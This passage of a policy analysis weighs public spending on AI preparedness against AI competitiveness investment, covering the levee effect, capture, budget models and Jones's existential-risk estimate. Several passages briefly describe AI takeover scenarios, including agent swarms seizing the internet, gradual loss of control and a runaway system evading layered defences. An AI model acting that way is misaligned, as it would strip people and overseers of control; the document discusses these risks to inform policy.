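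Premise 1 also assumes that only one side bears the burden, but China has put AI in its national emergency plan. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) notes that even Xi Jinping's position contrasts with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

Premise 4 has better support. In May 2026 CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, called this a striking turn for a government that had promised light-touch regulation. Lawfare reports that some officials went further, including Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, who suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must with new drugs. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, starts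 from CAISI's voluntary reviews and argues for compulsory ones that could block a release.

Yet the United States had no such rules when it made its harshest intervention so far. In June 2026 the government banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, the government had to use export control law because the country has no AI safety law. A government with an agreed procedure might have asked Anthropic to fix the safeguards first.

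Regulation might not reduce performance. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use. In the model, suitable standards for both improved safety and performance compared with no regulation, because each could rely on the other's commitment. This is only a model, however, and weak rules can backfire, as the paper's title suggests.

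Some supporters of the race still want much of the preparedness track. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that considers second place in AI "simply not an option", asked the government in 2025 for a round-the-clock centre to monitor frontier models and for compulsory disclosures from their developers. It also warned that AI lawyers could overwhelm the courts and AI-written comments could overwhelm regulators. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner opposes licensing but praises CAISI as an "early alert system".

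The objection therefore applies most to strong pairing that delays investment, such as a rule that a data centre cannot open until an agency has approved a resilience plan. Weak pairing barely slows AI development. The objection counts against preparedness itself only where preparedness delays a release, and most measures that delay releases are prevention rather than preparedness.

### False security and the levee effect

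A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the surrounding land. It stops ordinary floods, so people build houses behind it. When a flood eventually overtops the levee, it destroys more than it would have if nobody had built there. Researchers call this the levee effect, and the same could happen with AI:

1. People take more risks when they feel protected.
2. Preparedness will make developers, hospitals and ministers feel protected from AI.
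3. They will therefore release and adopt AI faster, and keep fewer alternatives to it.
4. A disaster that exceeds the protection will then do more damage.

The evidence from rivers is fairly strong. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50 percent compared with areas without levees, although the effect weakened over the following decades. Levees in one district on the Mississippi prevented $51 million of flood damage a year, but researchers led by UC Davis concluded that a levee failure could make the long-term damage far worse than if the levees had never existed.

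A levee can still be a good investment if people build more houses behind it. Suppose a flood costs $50,000 for each house it reaches, and a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100.

| | Houses | Loss in one flood | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1,000 | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| Levee, no new building | 1,000 | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Levee, 50 percent more houses | 1,500 | $75 million | $0.75 million |
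| Levee, five times as many houses | 5,000 | $250 million | $2.5 million |

The levee reduces average losses until there are five times as many houses. But every new house adds to the losses from the worst flood, so the levee effect matters most to a government that worries more about a single disaster than about average yearly losses.

Studies of individual behavior show a similar pattern. Economists call taking more risk in response to protection "risk compensation". *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data and found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more. However, *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence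 either way. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance when someone wore a mask, but in 5 of 6 field experiments they kept the same distance or more.

Even complete risk compensation can leave most of the benefit intact. *The Potential Impact of Preventive HIV Vaccines in China* modelled a vaccine that would avert 23 percent of infections over ten years, or 18 percent if vaccinated people gave up all their extra caution.

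Competition could lead AI companies to cancel out safety improvements by building riskier systems. A model by Robert Trager and four colleagues, which the research group Modeling Cooperation turned into a web app, shows how. Suppose a breakthrough halves the risk of disaster at every level of performance, so that an AI system with a performance of 10 carries a risk of 1 percent instead of 2. If risk rises in proportion to performance, a company that wants to beat its rivals can push performance to 20, which brings the risk back to 2 percent. But if nobody can build anything above 12, the risk rises only to 1.2 percent. Small safety improvements may therefore fail to reduce risk when companies have been limiting performance for safety's sake, while large ones still help.

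That model is about making AI systems safer, which is prevention. Resilience mostly protects people who do not decide when to release an AI system, so it would affect a developer's decision mainly by changing how much the developer expects to pay for damage. If a system would do $30 million of damage and its developer would bear $5 million of that, the developer will buy a $4 million safeguard that prevents all of it. If public spending on resilience halves the damage, the developer's share falls to $2.5 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. The developer then skips the safeguard, and society suffers $15 million of damage instead of none. The government could restore the incentive by making the developer liable for more than about 27 percent of the remaining damage.

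It is unclear how often developers reason this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option even where the maximum private risk was 90 percent. They were not AI executives, but the result suggests that a race can make people reckless even without a false sense of security. Investment in competitiveness may add to the problem. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power lowers safety if better systems are sufficiently harder to make safe.

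To some extent, governments want the levee effect among users of AI. The British Treasury argued that protection would encourage firms and public services to adopt AI. Adoption is beneficial if a hospital gains a useful tool it can manage without, but dangerous if the hospital dismisses the staff who know how to do the work by hand.

The best reply also comes from research on floods. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use data. It found that towns behind levees grew faster after construction, but that laws and regulations may since have gradually reversed the effect. Such rules have to cover the right places. As much as 24 percent of American development is within 250 metres of a mapped high-risk flood zone, according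 to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *How the 'Safe Development Paradox' Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*. AI developers could similarly build systems that fall just below a regulatory threshold.

The risk that preparedness creates false security is a reason to design it carefully. It is a stronger argument against weak pairing, which can be like funding a levee and the houses behind it with no rule about what people may build. The same risk favours a form of strong pairing in which, for example, a hospital gets a subsidy for AI only if it can show that it could keep treating patients without the AI.

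### Harms that nobody could absorb

Resilience assumes that there will be a society left to recover. Critics who fear the worst outcomes from AI therefore reach a very different conclusion from Sacks:

1. AI could cause irreversible harm, such as a permanent loss of control or an extreme pandemic.
2. Resilience cannot undo such harm, so only prevention can deal with it.
3. Governments have limited money and attention, and a resilience plan lets ministers feel that they have dealt with the danger.
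4. Therefore pairing may displace prevention, including limits on development.

Some AI company leaders became unlikely supporters of limits in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Garekar reports that Amodei asked developers to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He also wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China, because one company acting alone would not be enough. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

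The argument for a halt rests on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. An unnecessary halt would lose the world some years of benefits, whereas continuing could be a mistake that nobody can correct. *Radical Optionality* sets out this case for moratoriums on certain kinds of AI research, along with their drawbacks. Development might move to countries with less oversight, and people who need a new medicine would wait longer for it.

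Premise 2 is true only of some disasters. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control, in which companies, ministries and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. A society could still respond by limiting automation in critical roles, auditing decisions, and removing AI systems that decide badly, as competition authorities undo harmful corporate decisions. But Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some harms could become permanent if left unchecked even briefly. Resilience helps much less against a sudden takeover, or a pathogen that kills most people before anyone notices it.

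The choice between resilience and prevention depends on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose ordinary AI incidents will cost 100 over a decade and an irreversible catastrophe would cost 10,000. In this example, resilience halves the cost of ordinary incidents but does nothing about the catastrophe, while prevention cuts the expected cost of both by 30 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe | Saved by resilience | Saved by prevention | Saved by both |
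|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 33 | 68 |
| 1% | 50 | 60 | 95 |
| 5% | 50 | 180 | 215 |

If prevention and resilience cost the same, prevention is the better investment once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 0.7 percent. But adding resilience to prevention saves another 35 in every row. Fear of catastrophe is therefore a reason to fund prevention first, but not to reject resilience unless the money has run out.

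The layers can also support each other. A runaway AI system would need computers, money and time, so responders who can trace agents and disconnect servers might stop it before the harm became permanent. Slower development would give hospitals longer to prepare. Layers help less against an AI system clever enough to defeat all of them in the same way, which is the case that most worries supporters of a halt.

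There is little sign so far that resilience displaces prevention. The American budget request would increase money for testing models and cut money for cyber defence. When Trump rejected a slowdown, he called the fears "a hoax" and said that the only safeguard needed was a "strong and smart" president. He did not claim that the country was resilient. Climate policy also divides money between preventing harm and adapting to it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation, so paying for adaptation need not crowd out prevention.

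Prevention also has weaknesses. The plan OpenAI published in June 2026 would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. A government would be unwise to rely only on controls this weak.

These objections apply to a plan that includes competitiveness investment and resilience but no prevention, and to a strong pairing rule that a minister could satisfy with back-ups alone. They are not objections to preparedness itself. People who want development to halt would also reject the competitiveness investment, because if building more powerful AI is too dangerous, no amount of resilience spending justifies subsidising it.

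### Relabelling and capture

An official who wants to subsidise a technology company can often get the money more easily by calling it security. Critics on both the left and the right suspect that pairing would encourage this:

1. Security spending is easier to defend than industrial subsidy.
2. The companies that create AI risks also have much of the expertise needed to reduce them.
3. A combined plan therefore lets governments relabel subsidies as preparedness, and lets companies profit from both the risk and the defence.
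4. The public then pays for protection that it does not get.

The AI Now Institute's essay collection *AI Nationalism(s)* (March 2024) makes the broadest case from the left. It puts the question "why AI?" before the question of how governments should support it, and argues that they should weigh educational software against school lunches, and medical AI against care at home. It also criticises the "de-risking state", in which a government creates a profitable market for private companies but bears most of the risk. In a chapter on Britain, Matt Davies warned that the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, could end up providing voluntary services to large incumbent companies. Max von Thun argued that Europe's wish for AI champions had led politicians to undermine efforts to regulate the industry.

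Several later events fit this critique. In 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation proposed giving the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, "an explicit export promotion mandate" and suggested that its consortium members could act as "de facto embassies" for American AI. The administration later justified more testing, in its 2027 request for CAISI, partly as a way to spread American AI abroad. The European Commission has proposed delaying its rules for high-risk systems. In Britain, AI companies are supplying the biosecurity laboratory with credits for their own models.

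Other developments count against it. The Sovereign AI Fund buys shares, so the British public can share in the profits as well as the risk. Britain's institute has made emotional dependence on AI companions a research priority, which does little for the companies that sell them. In the United States, June's ban showed that the government would act against a leading developer. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that strict liability for standalone software begins in Europe on 9 December 2026. This will shift some of the risk back to companies.

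Critics on the right mainly worry that safety rules protect large companies from competition. Sacks said that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", and accused companies that wanted an exemption from antitrust law of trying to "form a cartel". He also questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that licensing could become a "moat" around incumbents, and that lawsuits and industry standards would be better. Lawsuits make companies more careful, but they come after the harm, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

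Trump made almost the opposite accusation, that the proposed regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. He and Sacks are probably not both right about the same rules. An expensive safety test would hurt small developers more than large ones, while a limit on the most powerful models would mainly restrain the leading developers.

Governments can limit capture without giving up on preparedness. They can let any supplier bid for defensive work, publish the results, and pay independent assessors to check them. OpenAI's plan assumes a new market of private assessors, but with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government body might be faster and more independent.

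Relabelling is a bigger problem for strong pairing than for weak pairing. A false label misleads readers under weak pairing, but a binding rule gives officials a reason to mislabel spending. If Britain had to spend 5 percent of a £1 billion data centre programme on preparedness, officials could meet part of the £50 million requirement by reclassifying the £18 million chip design academy, without protecting anyone. This objection doesn't weaken the case for preparedness itself, because a hospital's back-ups work however they are classified in the budget.

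### Separate budgets on their own merits

Even a government with perfectly honest labels might ask why the two budgets need to meet:

1. A government should fund a measure if its benefits exceed its costs.
2. The benefits of a preparedness measure do not depend on what the government spends on AI competitiveness.
3. Much of preparedness is useful in any emergency, so public health, cyber and emergency agencies can provide it without an AI programme.
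4. Therefore each budget should stand on its own case.

A fixed link between the two budgets can produce bad decisions. Suppose preparedness spending must equal 5 percent of public investment in AI, and the government cancels a £750 million supercomputer. Preparedness would lose £37.5 million, even though criminals would still have the same AI models and hospitals would still have the same weaknesses. If AI investment rose, the link could also force the government to spend more on preparedness after it had bought everything worth buying.

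Premise 3 is largely right, as the PHP emergency showed. The exceptions are tasks specific to AI, such as tracing an agent to its owner. Bernardi and colleagues also allow for the money to go to existing institutions, outside organisations or new bodies. AI Now's question applies to an AI emergency centre too, which has to be a better use of the money than more nurses or a better power grid. CNAS wants capacities for situational awareness, policy agility and incident response in AI, and existing agencies could house much of that work.

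Premise 2 is the weak point. The resilience programme that costs 2 a year reduces the costs of AI by 5 percent. If those costs are 30, it saves 1.5, which is less than it costs. If a subsidy for adoption then doubles them to 60, it saves 3 and is worth funding. A finance ministry that assessed the two proposals separately could approve the subsidy and reject the programme that the subsidy makes worthwhile.

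The objection also holds only if governments choose budgets on their merits. Healy and Malhotra's evidence on voters suggests that a good preparedness programme may still go unfunded. That risk is the main argument for strong pairing, but it has to outweigh the waste that a fixed link between the budgets can cause. Weak pairing is easier to defend, because officials can plan the two budgets together and still judge each measure by its own costs and benefits. The objection doesn't rule out preparedness spending either, though much of it would no longer be labelled as AI policy.

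### A country that imports all its AI

A hypothetical country of five million people has no AI developers, chip factories or data centres. Its banks, hospitals and ministries rent models from American and Chinese companies. It can invest in competitiveness only by training people and helping organisations adopt AI. It must take the models as given, which is also where Bernardi and colleagues start in defining adaptation.

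Most of the objection about cost and delay does not apply to a country that imports its AI, because it has no frontier lead to lose, though slow adoption could still reduce its growth. Regulation could also cause diplomatic trouble. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September 2026 that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. An importer that set up its own regulator might therefore annoy the government of its main supplier, but buying back-ups for its hospitals would not.

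A false sense of security is still a problem among AI users, since a well-protected bank may dismiss the staff who could run it without AI. But no foreign developer will release a model earlier because a small country has rehearsed an emergency.

The objection that some harms are too large for anyone to absorb is more serious for a country that cannot halt AI development or test models before their release. Such a country can screen DNA orders, refuse to buy risky systems and support international agreements, but other governments will make the most important decisions. Anthropic's customers there would also have had no say in June's ban on the company's models, so the country's hospitals would do well to have a second supplier.

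In a country with no domestic AI industry, officials have less reason to disguise subsidies as security spending. Foreign companies could still capture that spending, because the ones that supply the AI may also be the only ones offering defenses against it.

A country needs protection whether or not it has an industrial policy, which strengthens the case for judging investments in preparedness and competitiveness on their separate merits. A criminal abroad can use AI to attack the country's hospitals even if those hospitals don't use AI themselves.

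The net-benefit argument for pairing still holds up well, because reducing the cost of accidents lets the country keep more of the gains from imported AI. The argument from uncertainty is at least as strong as before, since the country has no influence over how fast AI advances. The argument about public backlash is somewhat weaker because the country has no supercomputer or AI company to protect, although an angry public might still reject useful medical tools.

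Of the arguments for strong pairing, the political one is weakest for a country with no public investment in AI companies and computing. A rule that set preparedness funding at 5 percent of that investment would provide no money. If the country wanted a link, it would have to tie preparedness funding to other spending, such as what its public services spend on using AI.

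## How much to spend on each, and how to tie the budgets

Under a simple economic rule, a government should spend on preparedness until the last pound prevents one pound of expected loss. Expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 10 percent chance of £20 billion in damage counts as £2 billion. The budget is too small if the next pound would prevent £3 of loss, and already too large if it would prevent only 50p.

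### Finding the best sum

Suppose AI incidents would cost a country *L* in expected losses if its government did nothing. Spending *x* on preparedness cuts this to

*L* · exp(−*x*/*k*),

where *k* measures how expensive protection is. The first pounds achieve the most, because officials can start with the worst weaknesses. If *k* is £1 billion, every £0.69 billion of spending halves whatever loss remains.

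The government wants the smallest total of spending and remaining loss. The last pound prevents (*L*/*k*) · exp(−*x*/*k*) pounds of loss, and setting this equal to 1 gives the best budget:

*x* = *k* · ln(*L*/*k*).

| Expected loss without preparedness (£bn) | Best budget (£bn) | Budget as a share of that loss | Loss that remains (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 35% | 1 |
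| 5 | 1.6 | 32% | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 23% | 1 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 15% | 1 |

If *L* is below £1 billion, even the first pound spent prevents less than a pound of loss, so the best budget is zero. Above that point, each doubling of *L* adds £0.69 billion to the best budget. That budget leaves £1 billion of expected loss, because removing more would cost more than it saved.

In this model the best budget never exceeds 37 percent of the expected loss. The same ceiling appears in the Gordon–Loeb model, which economists use for companies' cybersecurity spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains that the ceiling holds for many kinds of protection with diminishing returns, but not for all. Protection that does almost nothing until it is nearly complete can justify a budget above 37 percent. This may matter for AI emergencies if a government needs several capabilities at once to stop a runaway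 system.

The ceiling is also too low if a government counts only the organisation's own losses. Suppose an attack on a hospital has an expected cost of £1 million to the hospital and £3 million to its patients. A hospital that counted only its own loss would spend at most £0.37 million on protection, while a government that counted both losses could justify up to £1.47 million.

A greater risk can warrant less spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* uses the example of an imaginary manufacturer with several databases, each worth $100 million. The best investment is $4 million for a database with a 60 percent chance of a breach, but $3 million for one with an 80 percent chance, because the first few million dollars remove nearly all of the larger risk. A government should likewise consider what the next pound would achieve against each threat, as well as how serious each threat is.

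Nobody knows *L* for AI, but underestimating it costs more than overestimating it. Suppose the expected loss is either £2 billion or £10 billion. A government that budgets for £2 billion when the expected loss is £10 billion ends up £2.4 billion worse off than if it had budgeted for the correct figure. The opposite mistake costs £0.8 billion. If both values are equally likely, the government should plan for the average, £6 billion, and spend about £1.8 billion.

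Better records would narrow the range. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the 37 percent rule to controls on AI agents, points out that an organisation cannot tell what those controls are worth if it cannot reconstruct what its agents did. A national incident-reporting system would therefore be of some help in setting budgets, even before it prevented any incidents.

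The rule also works for competitiveness investment, provided the government counts any extra exposure to AI as a cost. Suppose a £1 billion programme to help firms adopt AI would bring £2 billion in gains but raise the expected loss from £5 billion to £10 billion. With no preparedness, the programme would leave the country £4 billion worse off. If the government spent £1.6 billion on preparedness, the right amount before the programme, the country would break even. Spending another £0.69 billion on preparedness would produce a net gain of about £0.3 billion, so the programme is worth funding only if preparedness spending rises with it.

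### Why a fixed ratio is usually wrong

The formula does not include how much a government invests in AI. If a country imports all its AI and has £10 billion of expected losses, its best preparedness budget is still £2.3 billion. A country with large chip factories but little AI in its hospitals and banks may need less.

A fixed ratio between the two budgets is usually wrong, even if exposure rises in step with investment. Suppose every £1 billion invested in AI adds £0.5 billion to expected losses, and *k* stays at £1 billion.

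| AI investment (£bn) | Expected loss (£bn) | Best preparedness budget (£bn) | Ratio to AI investment | Budget under a 15% rule (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.7 | 17% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.6 | 16% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.3 | 12% | 3.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 3.0 | 7% | 6.0 |

The best ratio rises and then falls, because a warning service or an emergency plan costs about the same however much AI the country uses. The one exception is when twice as much AI means twice as many hospitals to protect, each at the same cost. In that case, *k* doubles along with *L* and the ratio stays constant. A fixed ratio therefore suits back-ups in individual hospitals better than it suits a national emergency centre.

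A crude rule can be far better than no preparedness budget. With £10 billion of AI investment, the 15 percent rule costs the country only about £6 million more than the ideal sum, whereas spending nothing would cost it £2.4 billion more. With £40 billion, the rule wastes about £2 billion, but spending nothing would be £16 billion worse than the ideal. Since voters seldom reward preparedness, a minister might reasonably choose the imperfect rule if it would last and a successor would cancel the ideal sum.

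### Jones's estimate for existential risk

The best-known attempt to estimate how much to spend on AI risk covers only human extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. Jones asks how much income people would give up to reduce that risk, assuming that somebody will build the technology anyway.

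In the model, one typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either causes extinction or does not. The probability is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−α*Nx*),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, α is the effectiveness of spending, and *N* people each spend *x*. The second term has the same shape as the loss in the model above. The first is a risk that no amount of money can remove.

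In his baseline, Jones sets the risk at 1 percent and assumes that half of it is removable. He also assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He values a life at $10 million, about the figure American agencies use when they assess safety rules, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

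| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of runs but zero in 33 percent, mostly because the risk was very low or the money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. By comparison, DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times article, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100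 million on AI's existential risk in 2024.

The large percentages seem inconsistent with the paper's own value of life. At a GDP per head of $85,000, spending 15.8 percent for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. That spending would lower the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft seems to compare ten years of spending with a benefit measured in single years of income. If the cost is counted in full, the first dollar prevents only about 40 cents of expected loss, so the best baseline budget is zero.

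The case for 1 percent of GDP then depends on early spending being more effective than the baseline assumes. Ten years at 1 percent would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would have to lower the risk by 0.085 percentage points to break even. At the baseline's effectiveness, it would lower the risk by only 0.034 points. A smaller increase is much easier to defend. Spending $3 billion a year, about thirty times the world total in 2024, would cost the United States roughly $90 per person over ten years. That would be worthwhile if it lowered a 1 percent risk by just 0.001 percentage points.

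In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compares spending on the scale Jones suggests with what the United States actually spends on defence against asteroids. The asteroid spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones would use. Chevalier suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the expense to others because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. The comparison suggests that a budget on Jones's scale would be very hard to sustain, though it doesn't show how much governments should spend.

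In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York doubts that spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. He also notes that surveys of AI researchers may give biased estimates of the risk, and that total American investment in AI is only about 1 percent of GDP. Jones's minimum would thus match the entire industry's investment. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further, arguing that the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI dramatically, and that AI's economic value rules this out. If that were true, there would be little to spend a safety budget on.

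Jones's assumption that development will continue also matters a great deal. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask instead whether society should build transformative AI at all. In their baseline, even if it raised economic growth to 30 percent a year, it would be worth building only if the immediate extinction risk were no more than 0.28 percent. At Jones's 1 percent, it would not be worth building. Like Jones, they consider current spending on AI safety far too low.

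None of these figures is a target for a preparedness budget. Most of the money Jones has in mind would go to prevention, such as research on controlling AI and treaties to limit it. The model leaves out the ransomware attacks, payment failures and lost jobs that much of the preparedness track deals with, so a government would have to budget for those separately.

### Fixed shares

The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, is the best precedent for reserving part of a technology budget to study the technology's effects. In 1988 James Watson, who led the project at the National Institutes of Health, promised to spend part of its budget on research into ethical, legal and social issues. The share began at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991, and in 1993 Congress required it to be "not less than 5 percent" (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical,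 legal, and social implications research*).

The funding has continued for two decades since the project ended. It rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The Department of Energy, the project's other American funder, adopted its own 3 percent share after Senator Al Gore challenged an official about it, but later closed that programme. The department's part in genome research was smaller than the NIH's, so the legal requirement may not be the only reason the NIH programme survived.

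Dolan and colleagues credit the research with contributing to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination, a Supreme Court ruling on gene patents, and better consent forms for patients. Two of the three work at a centre that the programme funds, so they are not neutral, but these are concrete results for a fairly small sum.

The programme's funding was more secure than its independence. A working group that advised on policy clashed with Francis Collins, Watson's successor, who had vetoed its planned book on behavioural genetics. Its chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996, and the group was gone by 1997. Later advisory groups mostly dealt with the programme's own research grants. Andrews also reported that Watson had said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Similarly, a ministry required to reserve 5 percent of its AI budget for preparedness could spend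 the full amount and still ignore any warnings that came from the work it funded.

Nobody derived the 5 percent from an estimate of harm, and the sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly replaced Andrews, asked why the split should not be 50:50. The largest share anyone prominent has proposed for AI wasn't derived from an estimate of harm either. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in 2024, calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Its list of research topics includes resilience, but most of it is prevention, such as making AI systems honest and testing them for dangerous abilities, so a government could meet the target and still have no plan for a failed payments network.

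OpenAI came closest to testing a large share. In July 2023 it promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Six people told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to that. Tech Brew, citing The New Yorker, puts the actual share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or mostly at the end. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. A policy that reserves a share for preparedness would need to specify the total it applies to, the period it covers and who can enforce it.

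Governments can also meet a spending share by stretching the definition of what counts towards it. In 2025 NATO members replaced their target of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence with one of 5 percent by 2035 (ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026)). Of the 5 percentage points, 3.5 are for core defence and 1.5 for resilience and related needs, such as infrastructure and civil preparedness. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German think tank, told Euronews (2025) that the smaller share invites "creative accounting". The Washington Times reported that Italy's government at first wanted to count a planned bridge to Sicily. The American ambassador to NATO objected. A year after NATO members agreed the target, *How to Spend Money Wisely* (Embree and Procell, 2026) still called it "nebulous". Similarly, the security share of Britain's AI package can be anything from 17 to 75 percent, depending on what one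 counts as security.

Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. This would tie safety funding to private as well as public investment, and a country that imports its AI could instead tax its use of foreign computing services. But an earmarked tax ends if legislators don't renew it. The United States once funded the clean-up of toxic sites with a tax on oil and chemical companies. Congress let the tax lapse at the end of 1995, the fund ran down over the next eight years, and Congress did not restore the tax until the 2020s.

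### Conditions on public money

A government can also require companies and hospitals to take precautions before they receive money or computing time. This puts the protection where the new risks arise, which a national ratio between the two budgets cannot do.

American biology laboratories have worked under such a condition since 1976. An institution that takes NIH money for research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, must follow the agency's safety guidelines and set up a local committee to review experiments. The guidelines cover all such research at the institution, including work that private donors fund. They made safety review routine at universities without creating a new regulator. But a company that takes no NIH money can ignore them unless another law applies.

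The same gap would be wider in AI. Britain could require users of its planned £750 million supercomputer to report incidents and allow outside testing. But the main users would be researchers and start-ups. The largest developers could do without it because they have their own data centres. A government would have more influence over those developers if it offered faster planning permits or grid connections, which money alone cannot easily replace.

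Governments sometimes abandon conditions after they have paid. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, let officials require companies to share unexpected profits and to repay money if they broke their commitments. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's remaining grants into shares, as part of a deal that gave the government about 10 percent of the company. It also dropped the profit-sharing and repayment terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. A government that badly wants a factory or a data centre will find it hard to punish the company building it. Governments could avoid having to reclaim money by releasing it in stages, after each exercise or inspection.

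### Joint projects

In a joint project, both budgets pay for the same work. The Pentagon's DARPA ran its AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, a health research agency that wanted better protection for hospitals. Teams built AI systems that found and repaired software flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. Several teams released their tools for anyone to use. The contest developed American technology and produced tools that might benefit hospitals.

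Such projects make it easy to count the same pound twice. They also tend to favour the work that yields a product. A contest can produce an impressive tool while hospitals still lack the staff to install the fixes it produces. The agency responsible for preparedness should therefore help decide what counts as success, and some of the payment should wait until hospitals are using the result.

Countries can share the cost of protection that benefits everyone. In 2022 NASA changed a harmless asteroid's path by hitting it with a spacecraft. The European Space Agency launched its Hera mission in 2024 to study the result, with American scientists taking part. Chevalier treats this as a good example of cooperation but notes that hardly any other country contributes. Even a willing partner can promise work without funding it. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90 percent of large near-Earth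 objects by 2020, but at first provided very little money for the search. With AI, a country might also take advantage of others' restraint to develop its own models faster.

### Money released at a threshold

A trigger releases money automatically when something measurable happens. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues favour rules that tighten when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. They apply the idea to regulation, but a budget could work the same way. If a government laboratory found that a widely available model could carry out a cyberattack without human help, for example, reserve funds for hospitals and utilities would become available without a new vote.

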